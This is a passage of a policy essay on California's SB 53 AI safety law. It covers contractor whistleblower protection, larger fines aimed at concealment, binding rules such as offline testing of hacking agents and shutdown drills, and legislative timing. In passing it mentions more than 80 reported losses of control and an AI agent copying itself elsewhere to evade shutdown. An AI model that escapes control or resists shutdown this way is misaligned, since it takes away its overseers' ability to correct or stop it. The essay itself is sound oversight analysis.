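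People who follow SB 53 disagree about whether its whistleblower protections are adequate. Moses calls them relatively good and gives further changes a low priority, while Winshell calls them an illusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of amendments supports Winshell's view, because it shows that legislators removed contractors from the protected group. An outside engineer hired to test a dangerous model therefore has no protection under the Act if she reports what she finds.

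Protecting contractors, and every employee who sees evidence of danger, would have few drawbacks. Companies could reasonably worry that staff would leak trade secrets or details useful to attackers, but reports to the Attorney General avoid most of that risk. Officials also already have to limit who can see the confidential reports on internal use.

### Larger fines and more candid reports

Many people call for larger fines, but there is little evidence that they change behavior. The House's fee rises to $200 a trade for repeat offenders, though the committee can waive it, and nobody has measured whether those members then filed on time.

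Higher fines could also make disclosure worse. A company facing a larger fine would have more reason to promise little in its framework. It might search less thoroughly for incidents or ask lawyers to review what engineers write down. Some members of Congress delayed their reports until after an election in response to a smaller threat than a heavy fine.

Legislators could avoid much of this by raising the fine only for concealment. The current law sets the same maximum fine for hiding an incident, lying about risk and falling short of a published promise. If the first two carried a much larger fine, set as a share of revenue, an honest company could still make an ambitious promise and admit that it failed without risking that larger fine. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30% for later ones,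 but only if the model had caused harm or created an imminent threat. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### Binding rules

The best evidence that binding rules work is the SEC's 90-day wait for planned sales, which almost ended the quick sales that two-day reporting had not stopped. Prohibitions can also change what other people do. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* reports that after the STOCK Act confirmed that insider-trading law covered Congress, law firms advised listed companies not to give members important nonpublic information. A reporting deadline alone would have given companies no reason to be so careful.

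*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state information about new risks. Both make a good case against writing today's tests into law, but that case is weaker now than when Newsom signed SB 53, because the state has since learned about more than 80 losses of control, and most of that information came from an investigation.

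Newsom objected that SB 1047, by covering only the most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

The 90-day wait was easy to enforce because checking it only required counting days. AI has no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so a rule that a model must be "safe enough" would lead to the same arguments as a voluntary framework. Inspectors could check compliance with some useful rules without such a measure. For example, a state could require developers to test hacking agents on computers with no route to the internet, to prove regularly that they can shut a model down, and to wait a fixed period between an outside test and a release.

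A fixed wait would delay useful products along with dangerous ones, and a rival outside the state's reach could use the time to catch up. A developer could also pass a required shutdown drill but fail to shut its system down in an emergency, particularly if an agent had already copied itself elsewhere. But the drill would at least test something the company does, which a published shutdown plan can't.

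California has little time to decide. Moses notes that an ordinary bill usually takes effect the following January, so a rule passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. An urgent bill could start sooner but needs a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, and a binding safety rule would probably attract a stronger challenge than a duty to publish.
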